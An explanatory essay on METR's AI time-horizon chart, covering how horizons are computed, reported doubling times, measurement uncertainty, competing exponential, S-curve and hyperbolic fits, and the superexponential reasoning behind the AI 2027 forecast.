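The most quoted evidence on the speed of AI progress is a chart by METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It plots the length of the tasks that leading models can complete against the models' release dates, and does not include computing power. METR published the first version in March 2025 and kept adding points, which lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* has compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI down. METR's measure is narrower than the "AI capability" that people usually say is growing exponentially, and it depends on how METR turns test results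 into hours.

### From test results to hours

Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

To measure each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable human times. It relies on such estimates far more often for long tasks. When METR (2026) released this set in January,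 it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Each AI model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. How long the AI takes doesn't matter. METR then fits a logistic curve to that model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

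Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, close to the value METR's results imply for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The curve then predicts 80% success on tasks that take a person 12 minutes, 50% at two hours and 20% at 20 hours. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon.

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date, fits a straight line to the leading models, and reports the line's slope as a doubling time.

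### Seven months, then less than four

METR has reported several doubling times for different models and tasks. The best-known, about seven months, comes from the original chart of March 2025, which covered leading models released from 2019 to early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for public models, roughly half the original figure. Between these two reports, outside readers of METR's data noticed the change. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated separate doubling times for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 release, put growth in the new data at about tenfold a year.

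| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models 2019 to early 2025, original tasks (METR) | 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2024 (ryan_greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025 up to August (ryan_greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5× |
| Recent models, Time Horizon 1.1 (*METR Time Horizons*) | 3.6 months | 10× |
| Public models, November 2026 update (METR) | 3.6 months | 10× |

A hundredfold increase in the horizon takes just under four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and two years if it doubles every 3.6 months. These doubling times can't all describe the same exponential, since exponential growth has a constant doubling time.

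Part of the difference may come from the tasks. METR warned in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that it could not compare growth rates between the old and new sets over the whole period because it had not retested the models from before 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update changed the mix again, adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. It also gives four months as the doubling time on "the original plot", which actually showed seven, so even careful readers could easily have confused the two doubling times.

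### What a two-hour horizon means

A time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, covers misreadings of the metric, and METR answers many of the same questions on its own page.

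A two-hour horizon could mean that a model can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each. METR puts the truth somewhere in between. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across all the models. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts at a given task would have been all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. So running a model again after it fails helps much less than it would if the model had an even chance on every task.

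METR's human testers are also new to each task and know only its instructions, so someone who already knows the code would often finish faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's day of work. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of a model) could divide them up.

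### Does the method produce the trend?

Some critics argue that METR's method would make almost any improvement look exponential. METR fits its curve using the logarithm of human time, chose tasks whose lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and plots the results on a logarithmic axis. A METR researcher has replied that the exponential comes from steady gains on tasks spread evenly in log length.

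In a simple example, a test has eleven tasks, which take people 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes and so on up to 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours). Each new model solves every task up to some length and fails the rest. If the best model solves two more tasks every year, the longest task it can solve becomes four times as long every year, so the horizon grows exponentially. The critics are therefore right that steady gains in the score on such a test are the same thing as exponential growth in the horizon.

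But nothing in the method makes the gains steady. If the best model had gained two tasks in the first year, one in the second and none in the third, the horizon would have quadrupled, then doubled, then stayed the same. Growth of one hour per year would also be easy to see, because each doubling would take longer than the last. METR fits each model's curve separately, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates enter only when someone plots the results. They call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" and do not challenge it. The models could have fallen below the trend line, but so far they haven't.

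The charge has some merit, though it is more about what the trend means than whether it exists. In the example, the score rises linearly while the horizon grows exponentially, and both are calculated from the same passes and failures.

### From horizon to capability

METR's formula also describes growth that is exponential on one scale and linear on another. The odds of success on a task (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) equal (h/t)^β, where h is the model's time horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. If β is 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds on every task by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. A model with even odds on a task would have odds of 1.5 to 1 (a 60% chance of passing) after one doubling and 2.3 to 1 (70%) after two. As with Elo ratings in chess, the odds grow exponentially while their logarithm grows linearly. Psychologists who design exams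 usually measure ability on this logarithmic scale, where AI ability has been growing linearly for as long as the horizon has been growing exponentially.

Human time is easier for people to understand than the log of the odds. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it is also a fair measure of difficulty for an AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the data to convert human time into AI difficulty, and used the same curve for all 26 systems. In one version of their model, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task from the pattern of passes and failures, and allowed for similar tasks in a family being hard for the same reasons.

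The resulting curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same height on the chart.

The paper checked that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise by repeatedly hiding about a fifth of the task families, fitting its models to the rest, and predicting the hidden results. Both versions did better than a slightly improved form of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the period around GPT-4. For some of these systems, the new horizon estimate falls outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. The methods nearly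 agree on the strongest systems, so the flat stretch has little effect on the estimates for 2026.

In the earlier part of the chart, the time horizon rises from 2 minutes to 30. That is almost four doublings, or over two years of progress at seven months per doubling, but the difference between what a 2-minute system and a 30-minute system could do was small compared with differences in the rest of the chart.

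Nguyen and Fithian then plotted their model's ability scores, which don't depend on human task times. After rescaling to fit METR's axis, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a better record of a general test ability than of the time horizons in its title. This supports using the chart to see whether progress is steady, but undermines reading its hours literally. The match also doesn't justify calling the growth in ability exponential, because the score itself rises in a straight line and the rescaling involves raising 2 to the power of the score.

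Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that if benchmarks can only rank models, they can't settle whether progress is accelerating. This objection applies less to the time horizon, because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test. Someone could check whether the horizon had doubled by using a stopwatch and a new set of tasks.

### How far the numbers move

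Time-horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend line fitted to them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

Alexander Barry of METR examined the sources of such uncertainty in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The biggest is the choice of tasks, which can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the fall came from a group of five tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it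 had not trained on those tasks.

Another problem is that the logistic curve implies a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower. Barry changed every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without those failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Across a range of reasonable curves, Barry found that the 50% horizons of recent models could be up to 35% lower, and the 80% horizons up to twice as high.

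The human times used to measure task length are also uncertain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that seem longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

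Most of these errors look smaller when converted into dates. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, cutting the estimated horizon by 35% delays any milestone by a little over two months. As with the compute estimates behind scaling laws, an error that changes every model's result by the same factor shifts the line on a log scale without changing its slope.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend to account for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time more. If METR's testers on the harder tasks were better than those on the easier ones, as ErnestScribbler suspects they may have been, the long tasks are longer than they appear, and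 the true horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows.

Errors confined to the newest models also change the slope of the trend line. If the horizon seems to have grown tenfold in a year, but the latest estimate alone should be 35% lower, the growth was 6.5-fold and the doubling time is 4.4 months rather than 3.6. Barry's corrections mostly affect the newest models, which are closest to the limits of the test. Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

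A more precise claim is roughly that the task length at which METR's curve predicts 50% success for leading AI models has grown about exponentially for years at a time. The tasks are self-contained, automatically marked, and mostly in software. The 50% task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and has recently doubled about every three and a half to four and a half months. Saying that "capability" has grown exponentially requires a further argument about which scale measures capability. The narrower claim is still striking, and it is enough for most of the practical arguments that cite the chart, as long as they are about tasks of this kind.

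### Benchmark tasks and office tasks

It is less clear whether other kinds of work follow the same trend. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon has little meaning where the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success, as METR found in its follow-up on video understanding.

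In autumn 2026, figures from inside the AI companies made a more direct comparison possible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimated how often coding agents finish research tasks at the company without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

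These numbers are far below what a reader would expect from the METR chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extends METR's trend using models' scores on a capability index, and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model on September 1. At the same success rate, OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes, and the figure Naam takes from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon is about 9 minutes. Naam's estimate is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. When Naam compares figures for the same models rather than the best model, the ratios are 33 and 41.

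The ratios depend on an extrapolation, since 26.7 hours is nearly as long as the longest task in Time Horizon 1.1. But even a 33-fold gap is more than five doublings, so METR's measurement error probably can't explain it all. Some of it comes from differences in what counts as a task and as a success. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes them two hours might take one of METR's newcomers a day. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria, while a task at work may be vague or depend on a conversation the agent never saw.

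The gap looks even larger at the 80% threshold, because that threshold is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could finish. On the curve with a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks people give agents are impossible as stated, an agent must succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. The curve predicts that success rate only for tasks no longer than a hundredth of the 50% horizon, so the impossible tasks cut the 80% horizon tenfold. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections that critics raised.

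Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because the internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures for the two bands allow a rough check. A logistic curve through the March results crosses 50% at about 50 minutes of human time, and one through the October results crosses it at about 2.2 hours. The 50% horizon therefore doubled every five months, which is close to METR's rate. The same curves cross 80% at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so the 80% horizon hardly grew.

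The calculation is weak evidence because it uses only two points per curve and the 80% figures lie well outside the bands, but it suggests that Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the threshold. Agents got much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but improved little at finishing short ones nearly every time. OpenAI adds that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

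A low horizon at work is compatible with exponential growth, which can start from any level, but it does affect dates. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, the workplace would be about 18 months behind the benchmark at the recent rate and about three years behind at the old one.

Companies' descriptions of these results need the same care as the word "exponential". In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". The statement gives no success rate, so it doesn't establish a time horizon of a few days. A system that completes some three-day tasks can easily fail most four-hour ones, as OpenAI's own agents did in October.

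METR has also begun to test work that no program can grade. For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged the results. According to Newsroom America, they found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Anyone who extends the time-horizon trend to the automation of AI research therefore assumes that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to tasks without them.

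## Exponential, S-shaped or hyperbolic: rival curves through the same points

METR's trend line assumes that the time horizon grows exponentially. Other analysts have fitted different curves to the same published results, including one that levels off at a few hours and one that reaches infinity within months. Both seemed to fit much better than the exponential, but the comparisons unfairly favored them.

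### An S-curve with a ceiling of a few hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. In the best fit, the inflection point, where the yearly gain is largest, falls on June 6, 2025. Since that date had passed, Ge and colleagues thought a plateau might be near.

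A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the inflection date also implies a rough ceiling. GPT-5, released two months after the June inflection, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The fitted curve runs close to the data, so it must have been below that level in June, and its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

Later models exceeded the ceiling almost immediately. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, a figure first published in December 2025, though the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. The comparison isn't exact, because METR measured Opus 4.6 on a larger set of tasks than the paper relied on, but the gap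 is wide.

The old exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's result gives about four hours in February 2026. In January, Cotra extrapolated the long-run trend and got somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, but by March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, which treats ability as a product of two technologies:

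h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" means what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" means the gains from training it to work through problems in steps, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, with the inflection point fitted at November 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The fitted curve nearly matches METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models, with no sign of a plateau.

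The paper includes a theorem for the case where ability is the product of several such technologies, with inflection points at regular intervals. Until a technology reaches its inflection point, it adds a fixed amount to the overall growth rate, and afterwards it soon adds almost nothing. The growth rate therefore falls step by step as the technologies mature. This is slower than exponential growth, although Ge and colleagues describe it as progress that "continues exponentially" with a shrinking base. METR, by contrast, has measured a rise in the growth rate of the horizon.

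The paper's claims vary in strength. Its abstract states that the data do not support exponential growth, while the main text calls continued exponential growth plausible and says that data alone can't rule out either view. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the blunter subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". The defensible claim is that by late 2025 an S-curve fitted the data about as well as an exponential.

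### What the errors measure

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured horizons. Judging by the size of the numbers, the horizons seem to be in minutes. If so, the single S-curve was typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18.

| Curve | Numbers that set the trend | What its makers fitted it to | Mean squared error |
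|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 3 | horizons | 27 |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 6 | passes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | at least 12 | passes and failures on tasks | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 6 | passes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

The table can't show which shape fits best. If the contribution from reasoning is set to almost nothing, the two-part exponential model turns into METR's exponential, so its best fit would have an error no higher than 340. Its actual error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to something other than the quantity in the last column. Similarly, the two-part S-curve model contains the single S-curve as a special case but has more than seven times the error.

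Only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error in the table, which gave it an advantage. It also has one more adjustable parameter than METR's exponential, and extra parameters nearly always reduce the error on the data used for fitting. With 15 models, a polynomial with 15 adjustable parameters would fit every point exactly, but its forecast for the next model would probably be absurd. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, writing that comparing their two-part model with METR's exponential "is not rigorous" because theirs has more parameters, and that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair.

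A fairer test is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest, and score it on the hidden part. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares candidate curves this way on four measures of AI progress. For forecasting, the hidden part should be the most recent data, since a curve can fill gaps in the past well and still predict the future badly.

The choice of scale also affects the fit. Suppose one model has a horizon of 1 minute and a curve predicts 6, while another has a horizon of 160 minutes and the curve predicts 150. In minutes, the squared errors are 25 and 100, so a sixfold miss counts a quarter as much as a 6% miss. On a logarithmic scale, the sixfold miss counts far more. The horizons in this dataset run from seconds to hours, so a fit in minutes depends mainly on the five models released in 2025, and an S-curve has three adjustable numbers to match them.

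The logarithmic scale is the natural choice for judging whether growth is exponential, because that is a question about proportional change. The raw scale might be reasonable for someone who wants to predict next month's horizon to within a few minutes.

### A curve that reaches infinity

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong reached the opposite conclusion from METR's data, and the error behind it shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The post fitted a hyperbola

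H = C / (t* − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, t* is the date at which it becomes infinite, and q sets how sharply it rises. Even with q at 1, the reported mean squared error was only a third of the exponential's, and it fell further as q rose. The infinite date was November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3. All three have now passed.

An infinite horizon would mean that an AI system's chance of success never falls below 50%, however long the task would take a person. The post's author described this as AI that can do any cognitive task a professional software engineer can do, and noted that this need not include research breakthroughs.

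A reader of the code found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves, but fitted the exponential by minimising squared errors in their logarithms. It then compared the two curves by squared error in the horizons, which gave the hyperbola an advantage because only that curve had been fitted to minimise that error.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose four models appear a year apart and have horizons of 1, 4, 16 and 100 minutes. The exponential that fits best on the logarithmic scale predicts 0.9, 4.2, 19 and 87 minutes. It is never off by more than a fifth, but its squared errors in minutes add up to 167, nearly all from the last model. An exponential that starts at 0.41 minutes and grows 6.25-fold a year predicts 0.4, 2.6, 16 and 100 minutes. It is off by more than half on the first model, but its squared errors add up to 2.4. Both curves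 are exponential, so their shape doesn't explain the 70-fold difference in squared error.

When the reader refitted the exponential to the raw horizons, its total error was 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. A fuller write-up gave 0.209 for the hyperbola. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to logarithms, with a total error of about 1.3 against 6.9. The post's author agreed that the original comparison was wrong and added a correction at the top of the post.

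The mismatch had inflated the exponential's error about 12-fold. In the S-curve paper, METR's exponential also has about 12 times the error of the single S-curve, and again the exponential was fitted to logarithms and the S-curve to raw horizons. An exponential fitted to the raw horizons might still have fit worse than the S-curve, but a gap of that size isn't evidence that it would.

One comparison in the original post was fair, because it fitted every hyperbola in the same way. The error kept falling until q reached about 40. The growth rate of a hyperbola is q/(t* − t), so when q is large and t* is far away, the rate hardly changes over a few years and the curve is almost exponential. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, q = 40 corresponds to r = 1.025, very close to the exponential case of r = 1. Each increase of 1 in q had also made the date of infinity about six months later, so q = 40 would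 put it in the mid-2040s. The near date therefore came from the author's decision to cap q at 3, not from the data. The author chose that cap partly because critical exponents in physics are usually around 1, and partly by assuming that infinity would follow within months of a one-month horizon.

### Fewer independent points than the chart shows

The S-curve paper and METR's trend line both use only leading models, which makes sense for a question about the frontier but affects how a plateau would look. If a year passed without a new record, a chart of record-setting models would show a gap instead of a row of points at the same height.

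Measurement error can also create new records. Suppose five models all have a true horizon of four hours, and each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5. The highest of the five measurements will usually be around 6.4 hours, so a chart of record horizons would show 60% growth when there had been none. The effect is small when the true horizon grows tenfold in a year, but it matters more to anyone looking for the start of a slowdown.

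Many of the points are also closely related. The 15 models include three versions of Claude Sonnet, two of GPT-4 and two of o1. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that two of Anthropic's unnamed models on another METR chart share dates with public ones, and takes them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. All the models METR tests also attempt many of the same tasks, so an unusually easy group of long tasks would raise several horizons together.

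Standard uncertainty formulas treat each point as independent evidence. If 15 related points contain only as much information as eight independent ones, the real uncertainty in the slope is about 37% larger than the formula gives. The problem is worse for a bend than for a slope, because the evidence for a bend may come from a single family of models at the end of the record.

METR notes that because errors in models' results are correlated, two models can be compared somewhat more precisely than their separate uncertainty intervals suggest. It still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

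### Four trends that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) is the most careful of these attempts to name the shape of the data. It models the passes and failures directly instead of the time horizons calculated from them. Like one version of Nguyen and Fithian's model, it gives each AI system an ability score and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ability follows one of four trends over release date.

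Ability in this model is tied to the logarithm of the horizon, so a linear trend in ability, which has two adjustable parameters, means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic trend has three parameters and means superexponential growth if it bends upward. A power-law trend also has three and can bend either way. A saturating trend has four and follows an S-curve to a ceiling.

The analysis compares them with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model would predict a result it had not seen and so removes most of the unfair advantage of extra parameters. The scores differ by at most about six points, which the author regards as a tie. The dates at which the 50% horizon reaches a given length are much further apart:

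| Trend in ability | One-month horizon: mean (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic means are ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. Each interval is also conditional on its own trend being the true one. Someone unsure about the trend needs a wider range that includes the possibility that the horizon is never reached.

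A saturating trend can fit the data as well as an accelerating one because its ceiling is on ability, which tracks the logarithm of the horizon. The early part of an S-curve bends upward, and an upward bend in the logarithm means the horizon grows superexponentially. The saturating trend can therefore match a recent speed-up and still level off later. The S-curve in Ge and colleagues' paper instead applies to the horizon itself, so the horizon's growth rate falls from the start.

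The power-law trend could bend upward or downward, and the fit put almost all the probability on an upward bend, so within that family the data do not support growth slower than exponential. The data gave no information about a curve that reaches infinity. The estimated date of infinity barely moved from the prior, the range of dates assumed before looking at the data.

A METR commenter pointed out that the first version of the analysis omitted pre-2023 models, and guessed that a straight line or a slight upward bend would fit the whole record best. The author added the older models and found an even closer tie among the four trends, with scores within about three points of each other. But the longer record has a visible kink, which no single smooth trend fits well. A line with one change of slope might fit better than any of the four, but the author did not try it.

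The intervals in the table are too narrow because the analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, which its author thought "could be a big deal". ErnestScribbler later added that uncertainty to METR's own method, and the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by only 14%, although a systematic error in the human times would matter much more.

The analysis also claims that METR overstates horizons at 80% success roughly tenfold. Some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, which lowers the success rate on a random task. METR's staff agreed that a random task is the right standard, but replied that METR's curve already reflects much of this variation because it is fitted to easy and hard tasks together. The author accepted part of this reply. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's,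 so the criticism is unsettled. Under exponential growth, the stricter definition delays both milestones by only 20 months.

### Estimating a ceiling before the curve bends

An S-curve forecast depends on its ceiling, but the early part contains almost no information about the ceiling. In the table below, two logistic curves start at a horizon of 1 minute and at first grow fourfold a year. One levels off at 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, and the other at 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work.

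| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes | Ceiling of 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 |
| 4 | 204 | 250 |
| 5 | 506 | 929 |
| 6 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 8 | 985 | 8,676 |

After three years the curves differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A correction of that size at the end of a three-year record could easily change which ceiling fits best.

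By year five, the lower curve has just passed its inflection point, and the two curves differ by a factor of 1.8. METR's error bars for a single model have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Combining data from several models would give a better estimate, but a forecaster would also have to estimate the growth rate from the same points, which makes the ceiling harder to determine.

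One reason METR gives for not using a logistic curve is that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". But METR also calls the logistic "a poor fit" because growth hasn't slowed, and that wording is too strong. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is almost identical to an exponential over the existing data, so it fits just as well. The data rule out only low ceilings.

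### Every exponential becomes an S-curve

People often answer AI forecasts with the slogan that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that no process can grow forever, but argues that growth need not slow down just when someone analyses it.

Alexander's examples are UN forecasts that kept predicting an end to falling birth rates, energy forecasts that predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, and the paper by Ge and colleagues, which he ranks as the worst case. These examples show that experts can predict too early that a trend will level off, and can do so several times in a row. They don't show how often such predictions fail, because Alexander chose them for having failed. His essay also includes cases in which growth did level off, such as epidemics,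 which run out of people to infect, and the airspeed record, which has stood since ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h.

For a process that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the rule gives it another seven years, with a 22% chance of less than two. The 22% is correct if seven years is the median, because the formula is the extra time divided by the total time, or 2/(7 + 2). If seven years were instead the mean of a similar distribution, the chance would be about 40%.

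The choice of starting date matters more. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's trend changed shape around the middle of 2024, about two years before he wrote. Counting from then raises the estimated chance of another change within two years to about 50%. But a change of shape could also mean faster growth, as it did in 2024, so neither figure is the probability of a plateau.

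The slogan is reliable for things that physically run out, such as chips and electricity. It is less certain for the time horizon, which could become infinite without any physical quantity becoming infinite. Even where growth must end, it need not follow an S-curve, since a quantity can also stop growing abruptly or collapse. When one technology levels off, another may take over, as jets did from propellers, so overall growth can continue through several S-curves.

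The slogan can't be used to predict when a plateau will come because it includes no estimate of the ceiling. Epidemiologists can forecast a peak when they know roughly how many people can still catch the disease, a number they get from sources other than the case curve. Forecasting an AI plateau requires a similar outside estimate, perhaps from the supply of chips or the limits of a training method. Even a rough estimate could be useful, because if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a ceiling ten times as high delays the levelling-off by only about a year.

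## AI 2027: a forecast built on shrinking doubling times

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast published in April 2025 that went viral that year, gave much of its weight to a curve that reaches infinity. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that fully automates its coding in March 2027 and develops superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors, who belong to a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, considered 2027 the most likely single year for automated coding. Their medians were later, at 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2030 for Eli Lifland, because they thought it could arrive much later than 2027 but not much earlier.

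*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the date. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that a company could run as 30 agents per human research engineer, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's chart. It starts in April 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months and a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, the level of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It stops when the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, which Lifland put at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The forecast also adjusts for cost, speed, unreleased models and the help that AI gives to AI research.

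Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth in the horizon, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In their model, "superexponential" means that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

### The sum of the doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes seven months, as on METR's original chart. The second then takes 6.3 months, the third 5.67, and so on. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction d of the one before, n doublings take

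T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

As n increases, dⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/(1 − d). If T is seven months and d is 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months.

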